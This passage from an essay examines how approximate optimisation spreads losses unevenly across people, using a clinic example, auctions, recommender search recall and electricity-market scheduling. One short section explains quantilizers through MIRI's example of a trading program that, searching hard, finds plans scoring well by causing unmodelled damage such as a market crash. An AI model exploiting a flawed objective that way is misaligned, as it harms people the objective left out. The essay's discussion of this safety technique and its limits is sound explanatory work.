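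Prediction error is a good reason not to put much effort into closing the gap, but a weak reason to ignore the gap when closing it takes no extra effort. A 56% chance is still better than a 44% one, and the average gain adds up over a million such choices. The errors may also have a common source, and only error in the difference between the groups affects the ranking. If the clinic overestimates every benefit by 10%, its predictions are about 9 points too high for both groups, but the ranking is still correct.

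Optimising on estimates also tends to deliver less than expected, because the option with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate is too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser gets 0.85 less than expected on average. The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. The figures below come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which replaced some mistaken numbers in the original article.

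| Distance between the true values of neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Their 2006 article had given an average disappointment of only 0.22 for a distance of 1.

The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average disappointment at about two standard deviations for 30 equally good options. A solver compares a huge number of groups, although these overlap and their errors are related. Its optimum therefore tends to include people whose benefits the clinic has overestimated, and the reported gap between the optimum and a near-optimal solution tends to be larger than the real one.

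Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the average, and moving less reliable estimates further. Suppose that comparable groups average 80 with a standard deviation of 10. The clinic based its prediction of 99 for A and B on short telephone interviews, with a standard error of 10, and its prediction of 98 for C and D on full examinations, with a standard error of 5. The first prediction should keep half its distance from the average, and the second should keep four fifths.

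- A and B: 80 + 0.5 × 19 = 89.5
- C and D: 80 + 0.8 × 18 = 94.4

C and D are now clearly ahead. If the estimates had been equally reliable, the correction would have changed both totals in the same proportion and left their order unchanged. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that a second article, published a year after the first, offered much the same solution, also estimating the typical value from the options themselves, and had been cited only three times in 20 years.

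So estimation error supports premise 3 only in part. It makes the last percentage point of the optimality gap a poor guide to real benefit, but the remedy is to correct the objective, which may change the best solution altogether. A solver with a wide tolerance on the uncorrected objective might return either group.

More seriously, the objective may leave something out. Jessica Taylor proposed a response to this problem while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) gives her example of a program that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The more thoroughly such a program searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that scores well by doing damage that nobody thought to include in the objective.

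A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people have reason to trust, such as the plans traders normally make. It ranks them by score, keeps a top fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to the original probabilities, rather than taking the plan with the highest score. Suppose there are 1,000 usual plans, all equally likely, and one causes hidden damage of 1,000.

- Drawing from all the usual plans causes an average hidden damage of 1.
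- Drawing from the top 10% causes an average of at most 10, even if the harmful plan is among them.
- Taking the top plan causes damage of 1,000 if the harmful plan has the highest score.

In general, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so the average hidden damage is at most 1/q times the usual amount. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing scores higher on the stated objective without exceeding that limit on the probabilities.

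The strength of the guarantee depends on the starting distribution and the choice of q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, calls the approach risky because q can be turned like a knob. Each reduction in q seems to improve performance but adds risk, and failure may come suddenly. In the example, lowering q from 10% to 1% raises the worst possible average damage from 10 to 100, and the score alone does not show this increase.

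Near-optimal solvers do not provide this protection. A solver with a tolerance of 0.01% still searches for high scores and stops just short of the maximum, where plans that exploit a faulty objective are likely to be. It also does not draw from a set of plans that anyone trusts. Stopping early does not account for the possibility that the objective is wrong, so someone who defends an approximate solution on that ground would need a different way of choosing one.

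The choice between two groups can matter even when a clinic cannot tell which has the larger total benefit. A's own benefit from treatment may be 55 or 65 instead of 60, but A gets zero if the clinic treats C and D. When the objective is uncertain, two solutions can look equally good to the operator and still be completely different for the people affected.

### Premise 4: people behave the same

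The people affected by an algorithm's result often report the benefits and costs it uses. If they can predict how the algorithm will use their reports, changing the algorithm may change what they report. Auctions are the clearest case, because economists have designed some of them so that bidders do best by bidding honestly.

In a truthful auction, each bidder does best by reporting what the goods are truly worth to them, whatever the others do. The simplest is the Vickrey auction for a single item, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends this to several items. It finds the allocation with the highest total value and charges each winner the amount by which their presence reduces the total value to everyone else.

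Suppose a village hall is free for one morning and one afternoon. Ann wants the whole day and values it at $100. Ben wants only the morning, at $60, and Cal only the afternoon, at $30. The optimum is to give Ann the day, because Ben and Cal together reach only $90. Ann pays $90, the value Ben and Cal would have had without her, and nobody can gain by lying about what a slot is worth to them. Ben could win by bidding more than $70, but he would then pay $70 for a morning worth $60 to him.

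Now the hall replaces the exact method with a greedy rule that accepts bids in order of price per half-day, but keeps the VCG payment rule. Ben offers $60 per half-day, Ann $50 and Cal $30. The greedy rule accepts Ben, has to skip Ann, and accepts Cal, for a total of $90, 10% below the optimum. Without Ben, it would have accepted Ann, and the others would have had $100 instead of Cal's $30. Ben therefore pays $70 for a half-day he values at $60, so he loses $10 by bidding honestly. If he bids $40 instead, Ann gets the day and he pays nothing.

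Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, explain why this happens. VCG payments make each bidder's gain equal to the total value of the allocation plus an amount that the bidder cannot influence. No bidder can gain by lying if the algorithm always finds the best total, but when it falls short, a bidder who sees how to steer it to a better total profits from doing so. Ben's lie raises the total from $90 to $100, so he gains $10.

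Lying corrects the algorithm's mistake in this example, but bidders who lie without knowing one another's bids can also make the result worse. Nisan and Ronen imagine an algorithm that gives a single item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest price. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million, and the result is worth 85% of the optimum. Alice would then want to bid slightly less than Bob, Bob would respond by bidding less than Alice, and their bids would keep falling. Nobody has a best strategy, and Carol may end up with the item, at 50% of the optimum. A bound on the algorithm's loss for honest bids therefore doesn't limit its loss for the bids people actually make.

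The problem also affects ordinary algorithms. Nisan and Ronen prove that if an auction of several items uses VCG payments with an algorithm that is not optimal, bidding honestly can be the best strategy only if the algorithm sometimes withholds an item from the one person who wants it. Under their proposed fix, the second chance mechanism, each bidder can submit an appeal along with an honest bid. For example, Ben bids $60 and asks the auction to rerun its algorithm as if he had bid nothing. The auction compares both results using the honest bids, finds that the second is worth more, at $100, and adopts it. Ben then has no reason to lie unless he knows of a lie that the appeal cannot test.

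Approximation is particularly damaging to VCG prices because each price is the difference between two very large totals. Milgrom and Segal note that with 2,000 television stations, a 1% error in one of the totals shifts a price by 20 times the value of an average station. The FCC's falling prices avoid this problem. An owner has to know only that the price will never rise and that they can leave whenever it drops, so their best strategy is to stay while the price is above what the station is worth to them. This stays true however badly SATFC performs, although a check that runs out of time can cost the government money.

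The real auction had two exceptions to this, both unrelated to approximation. An owner of several stations could gain by keeping one out of the auction to raise the price of the others. Some stations could also choose to move to a less desirable band, which made the best strategy less obvious.

Exact methods do not guarantee honesty either without payments to encourage it. At the clinic, D's doctor could report a benefit of 50 instead of 48. C and D would then total 100, and an exact program would choose them over A and B. Premise 4 fails most clearly when honesty is the best policy under the exact method but not under the approximate one. The premise is safest when people do not supply the data, or when the operator has designed the rules around the approximation, as the FCC did.

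### Premise 5: a small total loss is a small loss for each person

Suppose the first four premises hold for the clinic. It had no time to find A and B and no simpler model to use, its estimates were rough, and its applicants were honest. It treats C and D, and the total is 1 lower than it could have been.

| Applicant | Benefit if the clinic treats A and B | Benefit if it treats C and D | Change |
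|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| B | 39 | 0 | −39 |
| C | 0 | 50 | +50 |
| D | 0 | 48 | +48 |
| Total | 99 | 98 | −1 |

The loss of 1 does not belong to anybody. It is what remains after subtracting gains of 98 from losses of 99. For any two solutions,

fall in the total = sum of individual losses − sum of individual gains,

so a limit on the left side is no limit on the losses, which can be as large as the gains allow.

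An aggregate guarantee, which bounds how far the total can fall short of the optimum, therefore guarantees nothing to any individual, however tight it is. Suppose an algorithm always reaches at least 99.9% of the optimum, and two applicants each need all 10 of the clinic's hours. One would gain 1,000 from treatment and the other 999. The algorithm may treat the second applicant and still meet the guarantee, while the first gains nothing. The same can happen under a 99.9999% guarantee with gains of 1,000,000 and 999,999, and such a pair exists for any percentage below 100.

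Exact optimisation gives individuals no guarantee either. If both applicants would gain 1,000, an exact program may return either of them, and the other gets nothing. Approximation widens the set of solutions the program may return. At a tolerance of zero, the clinic's program can return only A and B, while at 2% it can also return C and D.

The premise is true when nobody gains from the move to the approximate solution, because then no single loss can be larger than the fall in the total. When the clinic treats A alone instead of A and B, for example, the total falls by 39, which is exactly B's loss. The premise is also true when the total covers only one person, such as a shopper who sees a slightly worse list of products, provided that the sellers do not count. In other cases the operator needs a separate promise to each person, like Simon's list of minimums, and the clinic does not have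 enough hours to keep such a promise to all four applicants.

Sometimes an operator can decide in advance who bears the errors. When SATFC runs out of time, the auction assumes that the station does not fit and freezes its price. Fréchette and colleagues explain that the opposite assumption would be terrible, because the auction could end with stations that have no channel. With a frozen price, the government may overpay by millions of dollars because of a single unsolved check, but the station cannot lose, since it sells at a price it has already accepted. The clinic has no party like the government to absorb its errors, because whenever it chooses one pair, the other goes without.

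The proof shows that individuals can lose a lot even when totals are nearly equal, but it does not show how often this happens. Researchers have measured the effect in electricity markets, where a tiny change in total cost can move much larger sums between firms. Neither result settles whether A has been wronged. A's loss of 60 is not enough to show it, because C would have lost 50 if the clinic had found the optimum.

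## Approximation in recommendation systems

A shopper who sees a slightly worse list of products loses only a little. But a recommender uses one program for millions of shoppers, and sellers also have a stake in whose products it lists. The average loss can be small even when some users get far worse lists than others and some items are never shown to anyone.

### From a request to a list

When someone opens a shopping or video app, a trained model turns their past clicks and purchases into a vector, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. The model also computes a vector for every item. Training adjusts the vectors so that a user's and an item's have a high inner product (the result of multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products) if the user is likely to want the item. The system then searches for the items whose vectors have the highest inner products with the user's.

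*TGR* (2026) lists the stages that have been standard in the industry for a decade: retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking. Pre-ranking filters the retrieved candidates with a small model, so that the slower ranking model has fewer to score. Reranking assembles the final list, for example by removing near-duplicates.

If the retrieval stage misses an item, the system cannot recommend it, even if the ranking model would have scored it highly. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (2021) found in a range of experiments that interactions between the stages significantly affect the results, so testing each stage separately may not show how well the whole system works.

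Some operators have begun to merge the stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), by ByteDance's e-commerce recommendation team, describes a single model that handles retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking and processes the user's history only once. In production, it raised the value of goods sold by 9.74% compared with the separate models it replaced, and handled 3.2 times as many requests on the same hardware. Kuaishou's *GRank*, which has served 400 million active users since the second quarter of 2025, searches the vectors on graphics processors instead of using a prebuilt index. Both systems still narrow the catalogue before they evaluate items in detail.

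### Searching a graph of items

Finding the best matches is not NP-hard. A program can compare the user's vector with every item's in turn, and the time grows only in proportion to the catalogue. With 42 million items and 128 numbers in each vector, though, that takes more than 5 billion multiplications per request. Approximate nearest-neighbour search saves most of this work by looking at a small part of the catalogue. ("Nearest" here means best matching.)

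A widely used method is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, describes as the industry-standard graph index. It links each item to a few similar ones and searches by following the links. *SHINE* (2025) explains how a program builds the graph in layers, linking each new item to its M closest neighbours in every layer that contains it. Every item goes into the bottom layer, about one in M also goes into the layer above, and about one in M² into the next. With M set to 16 and 42 million items, the second layer holds about 2.6 million items, the third about 164,000, and the top layer two or three.

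A search then runs as follows:

1. Start at a fixed entry point in the top layer.
2. Move to the linked item closest to the query, and repeat until no linked item is closer.
3. Drop to the next layer, start from the item just reached, and search again in the same way.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a shortlist of the best items so far. Follow the links of each item on it, and replace the worst entry whenever a better item turns up.
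5. Stop when the links from the shortlist lead to nothing better, and return the best items on it.

*VectorMaton* (2026) notes that a longer shortlist (a higher ef_search) makes the search more accurate but slower. In this small invented graph, the search enters the bottom layer at E.

| Item | Distance from the query | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| E | 9 | X, Y |
| X | 5 | E, Z |
| Y | 6 | E, T |
| Z | 7 | X |
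| T | 1 | Y |

With a shortlist of one, the search moves from E to X and returns X because Z is further away. With a shortlist of two, it also keeps Y, whose link leads to T, the nearest item. A longer shortlist makes such misses rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because the search stops without checking the rest of the catalogue.

The usual measure of accuracy is recall, the share of the true best matches that the search returns. If it returns nine of the true top ten, its recall is 0.9. Operators measure recall by running an exact search on a sample of queries. They then typically pick one setting that brings average recall to a target such as 0.9 or 0.99 and use it for every query.

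The main alternative to a graph index is a partition index. It sorts the items into clusters beforehand and, for each query, checks all the items in the few clusters whose centres are closest to it.

### A user who stops at the first item that will do

Once the candidates have scores, the system has to choose a list, and the best list depends on how people read it. Simon's satisficer would start at the top, consider one item at a time and stop at the first acceptable one. In 2008 Nick Craswell and colleagues at Microsoft compared several explanations of why people click more on higher search results, and this one fitted the top positions best. Researchers call it the cascade model. (Engineers also call the chain of stages in a recommender a cascade, which is a separate idea.)

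Suppose a share pᵢ of requests come from users with interest i, and each item either serves an interest or does not. A user with interest i leaves satisfied if at least one item on the list serves it, and otherwise reaches the end with nothing. The share of satisfied users for a list S is therefore

f(S) = the sum of pᵢ over every interest i that at least one item in S serves.

A second item for the same interest adds nothing, because the user has already stopped at the first. The order of the items affects how far users read but not whether they find a satisfactory item.

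If an item satisfies an interest only some of the time, with probability aᵢⱼ for item j and interest i, and these chances are independent, the objective becomes

f(S) = Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − aᵢⱼ)),

where the product runs over the items j in S. One item that satisfies an interest half the time gives 50%, and a second such item raises this to 75%, so it adds only half as much as the first.

Choosing the best list for this objective is NP-hard. The usual shortcut is a greedy rule that builds the list one item at a time, always adding the item that raises the total most.

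### Why the greedy rule gets at least 63%

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this greedy rule reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%. To prove this, let F* be the value of the best list of k items, and Fₜ the value of the greedy list after t items.

1. Adding all k items of the best list to the greedy list would bring its value to at least F*, a gain of at least F* − Fₜ.
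2. Overlaps between those items can only make their joint gain smaller than the sum of their separate gains. The separate gains therefore sum to at least F* − Fₜ, and at least one of the k items would add at least (F* − Fₜ)/k.
3. The greedy rule picks the item that adds most, so it also gains at least (F* − Fₜ)/k. The distance to the optimum shrinks to at most 1 − 1/k of what it was.
4. That distance starts at F*, so after k picks it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ F*, which is less than F*/e for every k.

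The guarantee is a little better for short lists: 75% for two slots and 65% for ten. The proof uses only two properties of the objective. Adding an item never lowers the value, and an item never adds more to a longer list than to a shorter one contained in it. Both versions of f have these properties.

### Eight interests and two slots

Suppose eight interests are equally common, the list has two slots, and retrieval has supplied three items. P serves interests 1 to 4, Q serves 5 to 8, and G serves 3 to 7.

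| List | Interests served | Number served |
|---|---|---|
| G and P | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| G and Q | 3 to 8 | 6 |
| P and Q | 1 to 8 | 8 |

The greedy rule takes G first, because it serves five interests and the others serve four each. P would then add interests 1 and 2, while Q would add only interest 8, so the rule takes P. The list serves seven of the eight interests, which is 87.5% of the optimum and above the guaranteed 75%.

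The rule loses an average of one satisfied user per eight requests, and the entire loss falls on users with interest 8. Because the rule is deterministic, it fails them on every request as long as the candidates stay the same. If the eight interests belong to one person in different moods, that person has one disappointing visit in eight. If they belong to eight people whom the system cannot tell apart, one of them never finds anything. If that person then stops using the app, the same list satisfies everyone who remains, and the measured success rate rises from 87.5% to 100%.

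The creators' results change even more than the users'. In the greedy list, G comes first and satisfies five interests, P satisfies two and Q none. In the best list, P and Q satisfy four each and G none. Compared with the best list, the greedy list gives Q's creator four fewer satisfied interests, P's creator two fewer and G's creator five more, for a net loss of one.

With three candidates, an exact program would find P and Q immediately. With a thousand candidates and ten slots, the operator could try swapping each listed item for each unlisted one and keep any swap that helps, which takes about 10,000 trials per pass. Replacing G with Q fixes the example, so this loss is avoidable even when the best list is hard to find. But if retrieval had missed Q, no extra work on the list could help interest 8. A list-building program given only G and P would report them as optimal, with a gap of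 zero.

### Which queries the search fails

An average recall of 0.9 could mean that every query misses one of its ten best matches, or that one query in ten misses all of them. Recent measurements show that misses are spread very unevenly across queries.

Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned several indexes to an average recall of 0.99 on three collections of a million vectors. They used half of the queries for tuning and half for testing, and repeated this 20 times. The average held up on the test queries, but for between 5.0% and 19.2% of them, the index missed at least two of the true top 100 results. This mild failure became much worse when the queries were of a different kind from the items, such as text searches for images, and the indexes had been tuned on item vectors for lack of a log of real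 queries. The index then missed two or more results for between 51.4% and 99.6% of queries, and on one collection a partition index's average recall for the top ten fell to 0.37. Tuning on a thousand real queries largely removed this extra failure, although some indexes could not reach the target at any setting.

Approximate search can return nothing useful for some queries even when its average recall is high. In *Towards Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared indexes on 8.8 million text passages and about 6,900 questions from Microsoft's Bing search engine, with each index set to an average recall of 0.9 for the top ten. DiskANN, a graph index, found all ten for 76.6% of questions and none for 4.8%. ScaNN, a partition index, found none for about 0.9%. The team traced several failures of graph search to dead ends like X in the example above. On a collection of 10 million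 images, over 41% of the results from badly failed graph searches lay outside the true top 100, compared with under 2% for a partition index.

The failures can also be concentrated in particular groups. Mahdizadeh Shahri, Prammer and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Reducing Search Quality Differences in Vector Similarity Search*, indexed vectors for about a million words from multilingual Twitter posts and used a held-out tenth of the words as queries. Average recall was 0.87, above the target of 0.85, but recall was 0.21 in one cluster of words and 0.99 in another of similar size. More than 90% of the words in the first cluster were Arabic, and more than 92% in the second were in Latin script. Wide gaps between clusters remained with different vectors or a different type of index. Single words only approximate real searches, but a fault like this would repeatedly affect the same people.

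Dimitropoulos argues that recall makes approximate search look worse than it is, because the items that replace the missed ones are often almost as close to the query. In tests on four image collections, the share of returned images in the same class as the query barely changed as recall fell from 1.0 to 0.4. When a language model answered five sets of questions using passages from the search, the quality of its answers was similarly stable. Loh and Lee likewise note that for 92% of queries in one image collection, the 100 closest items were all within 1.1 times the distance of the closest one.

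But Dimitropoulos lowered recall artificially in these tests, and real failures can be more severe, as when graph searches ended up in the wrong region. In a question-answering test by Wang and colleagues, accuracy depended more on how many queries had a recall of at least 0.2 than on average recall. Answers were as accurate with a ScaNN setting that had an average recall of 0.90 as with a DiskANN setting that had 0.96. Scattered misses probably don't matter to a user who needs only one acceptable item, but a search that returns nothing relevant does.

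### Which items the search leaves out

Near-equal replacements protect the user but do not help the creator of the item the search missed. The creator depends on the item's retrievability, which *With Argus Eyes* (2026) explains as how easily a system can surface a document. Researchers summarise how unequal retrievability is across a collection with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all documents are equally easy to retrieve and close to 1 if a few documents account for nearly all the retrievability.

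In graph indexes, how easily a search finds an item can depend on incidental details of how the index was built. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) reports that searches visit some "hub" items much more often than others. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) found that HNSW's recall is related to the order in which items are added. According to *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024), replacing old items with new ones in HNSW sometimes leaves an item with no links leading to it, so searches can't reach it unless it is the entry point. This is extremely rare when an index is first built but becomes a problem as updates accumulate.

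*Distributional Approximate Nearest Neighbour Search for Uncertainty-Aware Retrieval* (Jeunen, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that some items go unseen for reasons other than approximation. The experiment used 32 million interactions between about 201,000 people and 84,428 films, and retrieved 1,000 candidates per person. It measured recall as the share of people whose one held-out film was among their candidates.

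| Method | Recall | Share of all films retrieved for anyone | Share of the least popular fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.925 | 16.0% | 0% |
| Approximate search | 0.914 | 23.5% | 0% |

Exact search left out more films than approximate search did. The vectors put unpopular films out of reach, and errors in the approximate search brought in some films that exact search missed. Removing every search error here would serve users slightly better but exclude more creators. This result comes from one data set and one kind of model, but it shows that approximation may not be why a creator's film never appears.

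### Who can notice and try again

A user who sees nothing suitable on the list can scroll on, rephrase the search or use another service, but trying again helps less than one might hope. Wang and colleagues gave language models multi-step questions to answer by searching Wikipedia. When a first search failed, the models usually tried again, but two-thirds of these retries failed to find relevant documents.

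A creator cannot see the searches in which their item should have appeared. A video may have no views because the system failed to retrieve it, ranked it too low, or because nobody wanted it, and the creator cannot tell which. The creator could run test searches, but the results depend on the searcher's history as well as the search terms.

The difference is larger still when the items are people. Suppose recruiters search a database of CVs for the ten best matches to a job, with an average recall of 0.9. A recruiter who misses the fourth-best match and gets the eleventh-best instead can probably still fill the job. The applicant in fourth place has lost an opportunity without knowing it existed. If each search missed one of its ten best matches at random, an applicant who belonged in the top ten for five jobs would have one chance in 100,000 of being missed by all five searches. But if no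 link in the index leads to their CV, every search will miss it.

When an approximate search misses the fourth-best applicant, nobody has chosen to leave that person out. Defenders of approximate search can fairly point out that an exact search for ten applicants always excludes the eleventh-best, but that exclusion follows from the recruiter's decision to look at ten CVs.

### What the remedies cost

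Giving harder queries more search effort can make recall more consistent across queries. Mahdizadeh Shahri and colleagues built a system, RCheck, that sorts queries into 10 or 50 groups, runs exact searches on 2% of each group's queries to measure recall, and shifts effort from groups above the target to groups below it. Compared with the best single setting for all queries at the same speed, it raised average recall by 11% to 93% and brought 8% to 47% more queries up to the target. On the Twitter words, it reached a recall of 0.85 while handling about 41% more queries per second than a uniform setting. RCheck could improve recall without slowing the search because the uniform setting spent more effort than necessary on easy queries. It does not correct variation within a group.

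Another approach is to set a recall target for each query. *DARTH* (2025) lets the caller declare this target and stops the search once it is probably met. Loh and Lee class this as prediction without a guarantee. Their method, PQR-Search, provides a guarantee by bounding the probability that any given query falls short of the target, whatever the data. It applies a random rotation to all the vectors and stores a very short code for each, which it uses to estimate distances with a known spread of error. For each query, it computes exact distances to some promising items, uses the codes to discard items that are almost certainly no closer, and computes exact distances to the rest.

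The search method that Loh and Lee tested missed its recall target in 45 of 4,176,000 trials, far less often than its guarantee allows. A single query took about 2.5 times as long as with an HNSW index tuned to an average recall of 0.99, and HNSW was 1.3 times faster on batches of queries. So for collections of up to 100 million vectors, the largest tested, an operator who settles for an average target saves a modest amount of time and has not shown that a stronger target is unachievable. However, the guarantee applies to queries, so a target of 0.99 for the top 100 still allows one item to be missed, no matter whose it is. A query that fails may also keep failing until the operator draws a new random rotation.

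To treat items fairly, a system can choose at random among near matches. *Near Neighbor* (Har-Peled and Mahabadi, 2019) and *Fair Near Neighbor Search* (Aumüller, Pagh and Silvestri, 2019) independently proposed that every item within a set distance of the query should have the same chance of being returned. Both use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts items into buckets many times over so that similar items often share a bucket. The standard sampling method picks one of the query's buckets at random and then a random item from it, which favours items that share many buckets with the query.

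Suppose the query's three buckets contain A and B, A and C, and A alone. The standard method returns A two-thirds of the time and B and C a sixth each. Har-Peled and Mahabadi's method works in these steps:

1. Pick a bucket with probability proportional to its size, then a random item in it. This gives A three times in five, and B and C once each.
2. Count the buckets that contain the item: three for A, one for B and one for C.
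3. Keep the item with probability one divided by that count, and otherwise start again.

Each round now returns A, B or C with probability one fifth each, so all three are equally likely to be the final result. To save time, the program estimates the count instead of checking every bucket. In a speed test on a small data set, the program was still almost five times slower than the standard method at 100 buckets per query and almost 15 times slower at 300.

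*Sampling a Near Neighbor in High Dimensions* (Aumüller, Har-Peled and colleagues, 2021) measured bias in near-neighbour sampling on data from the music service Last.FM. Each eligible entry should have come up about 100 times. With the standard method, entries just inside the similarity limit came up 60 times on average, and one of the most similar came up 360 times. Fair sampling kept every count between 92 and 108, but in tests on other data sets it took roughly ten times as long. In an artificial case built for the paper, a less similar item was more than 50 times as likely to appear as a more similar one, because the more similar item had many close neighbours competing with it. The paper did not find this effect in real data.

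Giving every item within the limit an equal chance means that the user sometimes gets a weaker match. Aumüller and colleagues suggest that this could suit a newspaper that wants to show readers articles on the same topic from a different perspective, but they concede that other applications may need to favor closer items. The method also doesn't help items that fall just outside the limit or share no bucket with the query.

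Jeunen's remedy goes further by storing several slightly different vectors for each film. The vectors are spread more widely for films that few people have watched, because the positions of those films are less certain. With five vectors per film, the share of films retrieved for at least one person rose from 23.5% to 63.0%, and the share among the least popular fifth rose from 0% to 82%, while recall fell by 0.004. The index becomes about five times as large, though Jeunen proposes giving popular films a single vector to reduce this. The study did not test whether people wanted the newly retrieved films, and a later ranking stage could still drop them all.

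*Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) shows that if the candidate sets are uneven, randomising only the final order can spread exposure less equally than ranking by relevance. For example, ten users might have one slot each and two candidates each, a popular item that they all share and an item that no other user has. Choosing at random shows the popular item five times on average and each of the other items 0.5 times. If each user's own item is more relevant than the popular one, ranking by relevance shows those ten items once each and never shows the popular one, which is more equal.

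Other researchers therefore set rules for retrieval itself. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) gives two ways to choose score thresholds so that, with high probability, the candidates include enough relevant items from each group on average, even if the scores are less accurate for some groups. Both keep the candidate sets close to the smallest possible size. *FairSync* (2024) aims to give each group a fair share of exposure over a period. It notes that most earlier methods work at the ranking stage and need too much computation to run on a whole catalogue. These rules protect a group's share, so searches may still never find an individual creator in a well-served group.

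## Electricity markets, where nearly equal totals pay different generators

The cost of an approximate solution is easier to measure in an electricity market than in video search, where a creator cannot work out what a missed result cost. Every power plant has a stated cost, a schedule and a price for its output, so researchers can solve the same day's market twice, once approximately and once exactly, and compare what each plant earns.

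### Choosing which plants will run tomorrow

In the United States, a market operator, which usually owns no power plants, decides each day which plants will run in each hour of the next day. Schrock (2022) explains in *Optimization Methods for Day Ahead Unit Commitment* that the operator has to decide in advance because of the way large fuel-burning plants operate. Each owner submits an offer that states its price for starting the plant and for each megawatt-hour (MWh) produced, the plant's minimum and maximum output, how quickly it can change its output, and how long it must stay on after starting.

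The unit commitment problem is to decide which generators ("units") to run, and when, to meet expected demand at the lowest total cost. With 276 units and 24 hours, there are 6,624 on-or-off decisions, and the number of possible combinations has 1,995 digits. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026) describes the problem as strongly NP-hard, which means that it stays NP-hard even if all the numbers in it are small. So the table that solves the clinic's problem has no fast equivalent here unless P equals NP.

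Operators have a few hours at most to set prices. In California, according to Grid Status' *Off to the races*, bids close at 10 a.m. and prices are due at about 1 p.m. CAISO (2026), the state's market operator, launched an extended version of this market on 1 May, and on its first day the prices came a couple of hours late. Operators set their solvers a time limit as well as a tolerance. MISO (2020), which runs a market in the central United States, allowed 1,200 seconds and required a gap of at most 0.1%. Its cases took about 100 seconds without transmission limits, but with them a small percentage ended with large gaps.

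### One owner or many

When a single utility owned all the plants in its area, an approximate schedule cost it only the increase in total cost. Suppose a schedule costs $1,000 more than the best one because it runs plant B instead of plant A, so that A earns $50,500 less and B earns $49,500 more. A company that owns both plants loses $1,000, but if different companies own them, A's owner loses $50,500.

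Lagrangian relaxation, the older way to solve these problems, usually left gaps of 1% to 2%, which were good enough for monopoly utilities. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997), in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, first raised the problem for markets with many owners. They studied 17 units, based on data from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and found that schedules with almost the same total cost could pay individual units very different amounts. They warned that owners who knew this might misstate their costs to get a more favourable schedule.

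### Eleven schedules for New England

Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008) repeated the test in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, using real offers from all 276 units that the New England operator could schedule. By then, solvers could find the exact optimum of a simplified version of the problem that left out transmission limits. The optimal schedule cost $8,074,003 for the day.

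They compared this with eleven schedules from Lagrangian relaxation. That method starts with a trial price for each hour, lets each unit respond to the prices separately, and adjusts the prices until supply roughly matches demand. A heuristic then repairs the schedule to meet every constraint. The eleven runs differed only in how quickly the prices adjusted, a technical setting with no economic meaning.

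The eleven schedules cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the optimum. Each changed the surplus of 109 to 141 units, where a unit's surplus is its revenue minus the costs stated in its offer. The schedule that affected the most units cost 1.21% more than the optimum, and the one that affected the fewest cost 0.64% more, so neither was the cheapest or the most expensive of the eleven.

Some units gained or lost because the schedule used them differently. One unit that the optimum left off ran in some of the eleven schedules and lost up to $13,716, because it produced too little to recover its start-up cost. Others were affected by a change in price. The price in each hour is normally the cost of producing one more MWh with the scheduled units, so it depends on which units are on. In all eleven schedules, the price between 6 and 7 p.m. was more than $45 per MWh higher than in the optimum.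 One unit had the same schedule as in the optimum in most of the eleven cases, but it produced much of its output in that hour, so it made an average surplus of $479 instead of a loss of $2,387.

These errors raised consumers' total bill by an average of about $360,000 over the optimum, although the schedules cost only about $102,000 more. The algorithm was a textbook version that Sioshansi and colleagues had not finely tuned, so a commercial program might have done better.

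### Identical units and a better solver

Operators were already replacing Lagrangian relaxation with branch and bound, which usually leaves much smaller gaps. On the simplified New England problem, a branch-and-bound solver found five intermediate schedules before the optimum. The first of these cost only $398 more than the optimum, a gap of 0.005%, but its price for one hour was $114.95, compared with $59.72 under the optimal schedule.

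Two of the units had submitted identical offers. In the optimum they had the same schedule, and each lost $90.70 per MWh. In each of the five intermediate schedules, only one of them ran, at that same loss, and it was the same unit in four of the five. The offers don't explain which one ran, since swapping the two units would not change the total cost.

An operator that stops early therefore cannot use the objective to justify its choice between such units. Even an exact optimum must leave one out when demand requires only one, as with the clinic's two equal applicants. Schrock's method speeds up the search by combining identical units into one large unit and then dividing its schedule among them. How the schedule is divided does not affect the total cost but can matter to the owners.

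### Smaller gaps with larger effects

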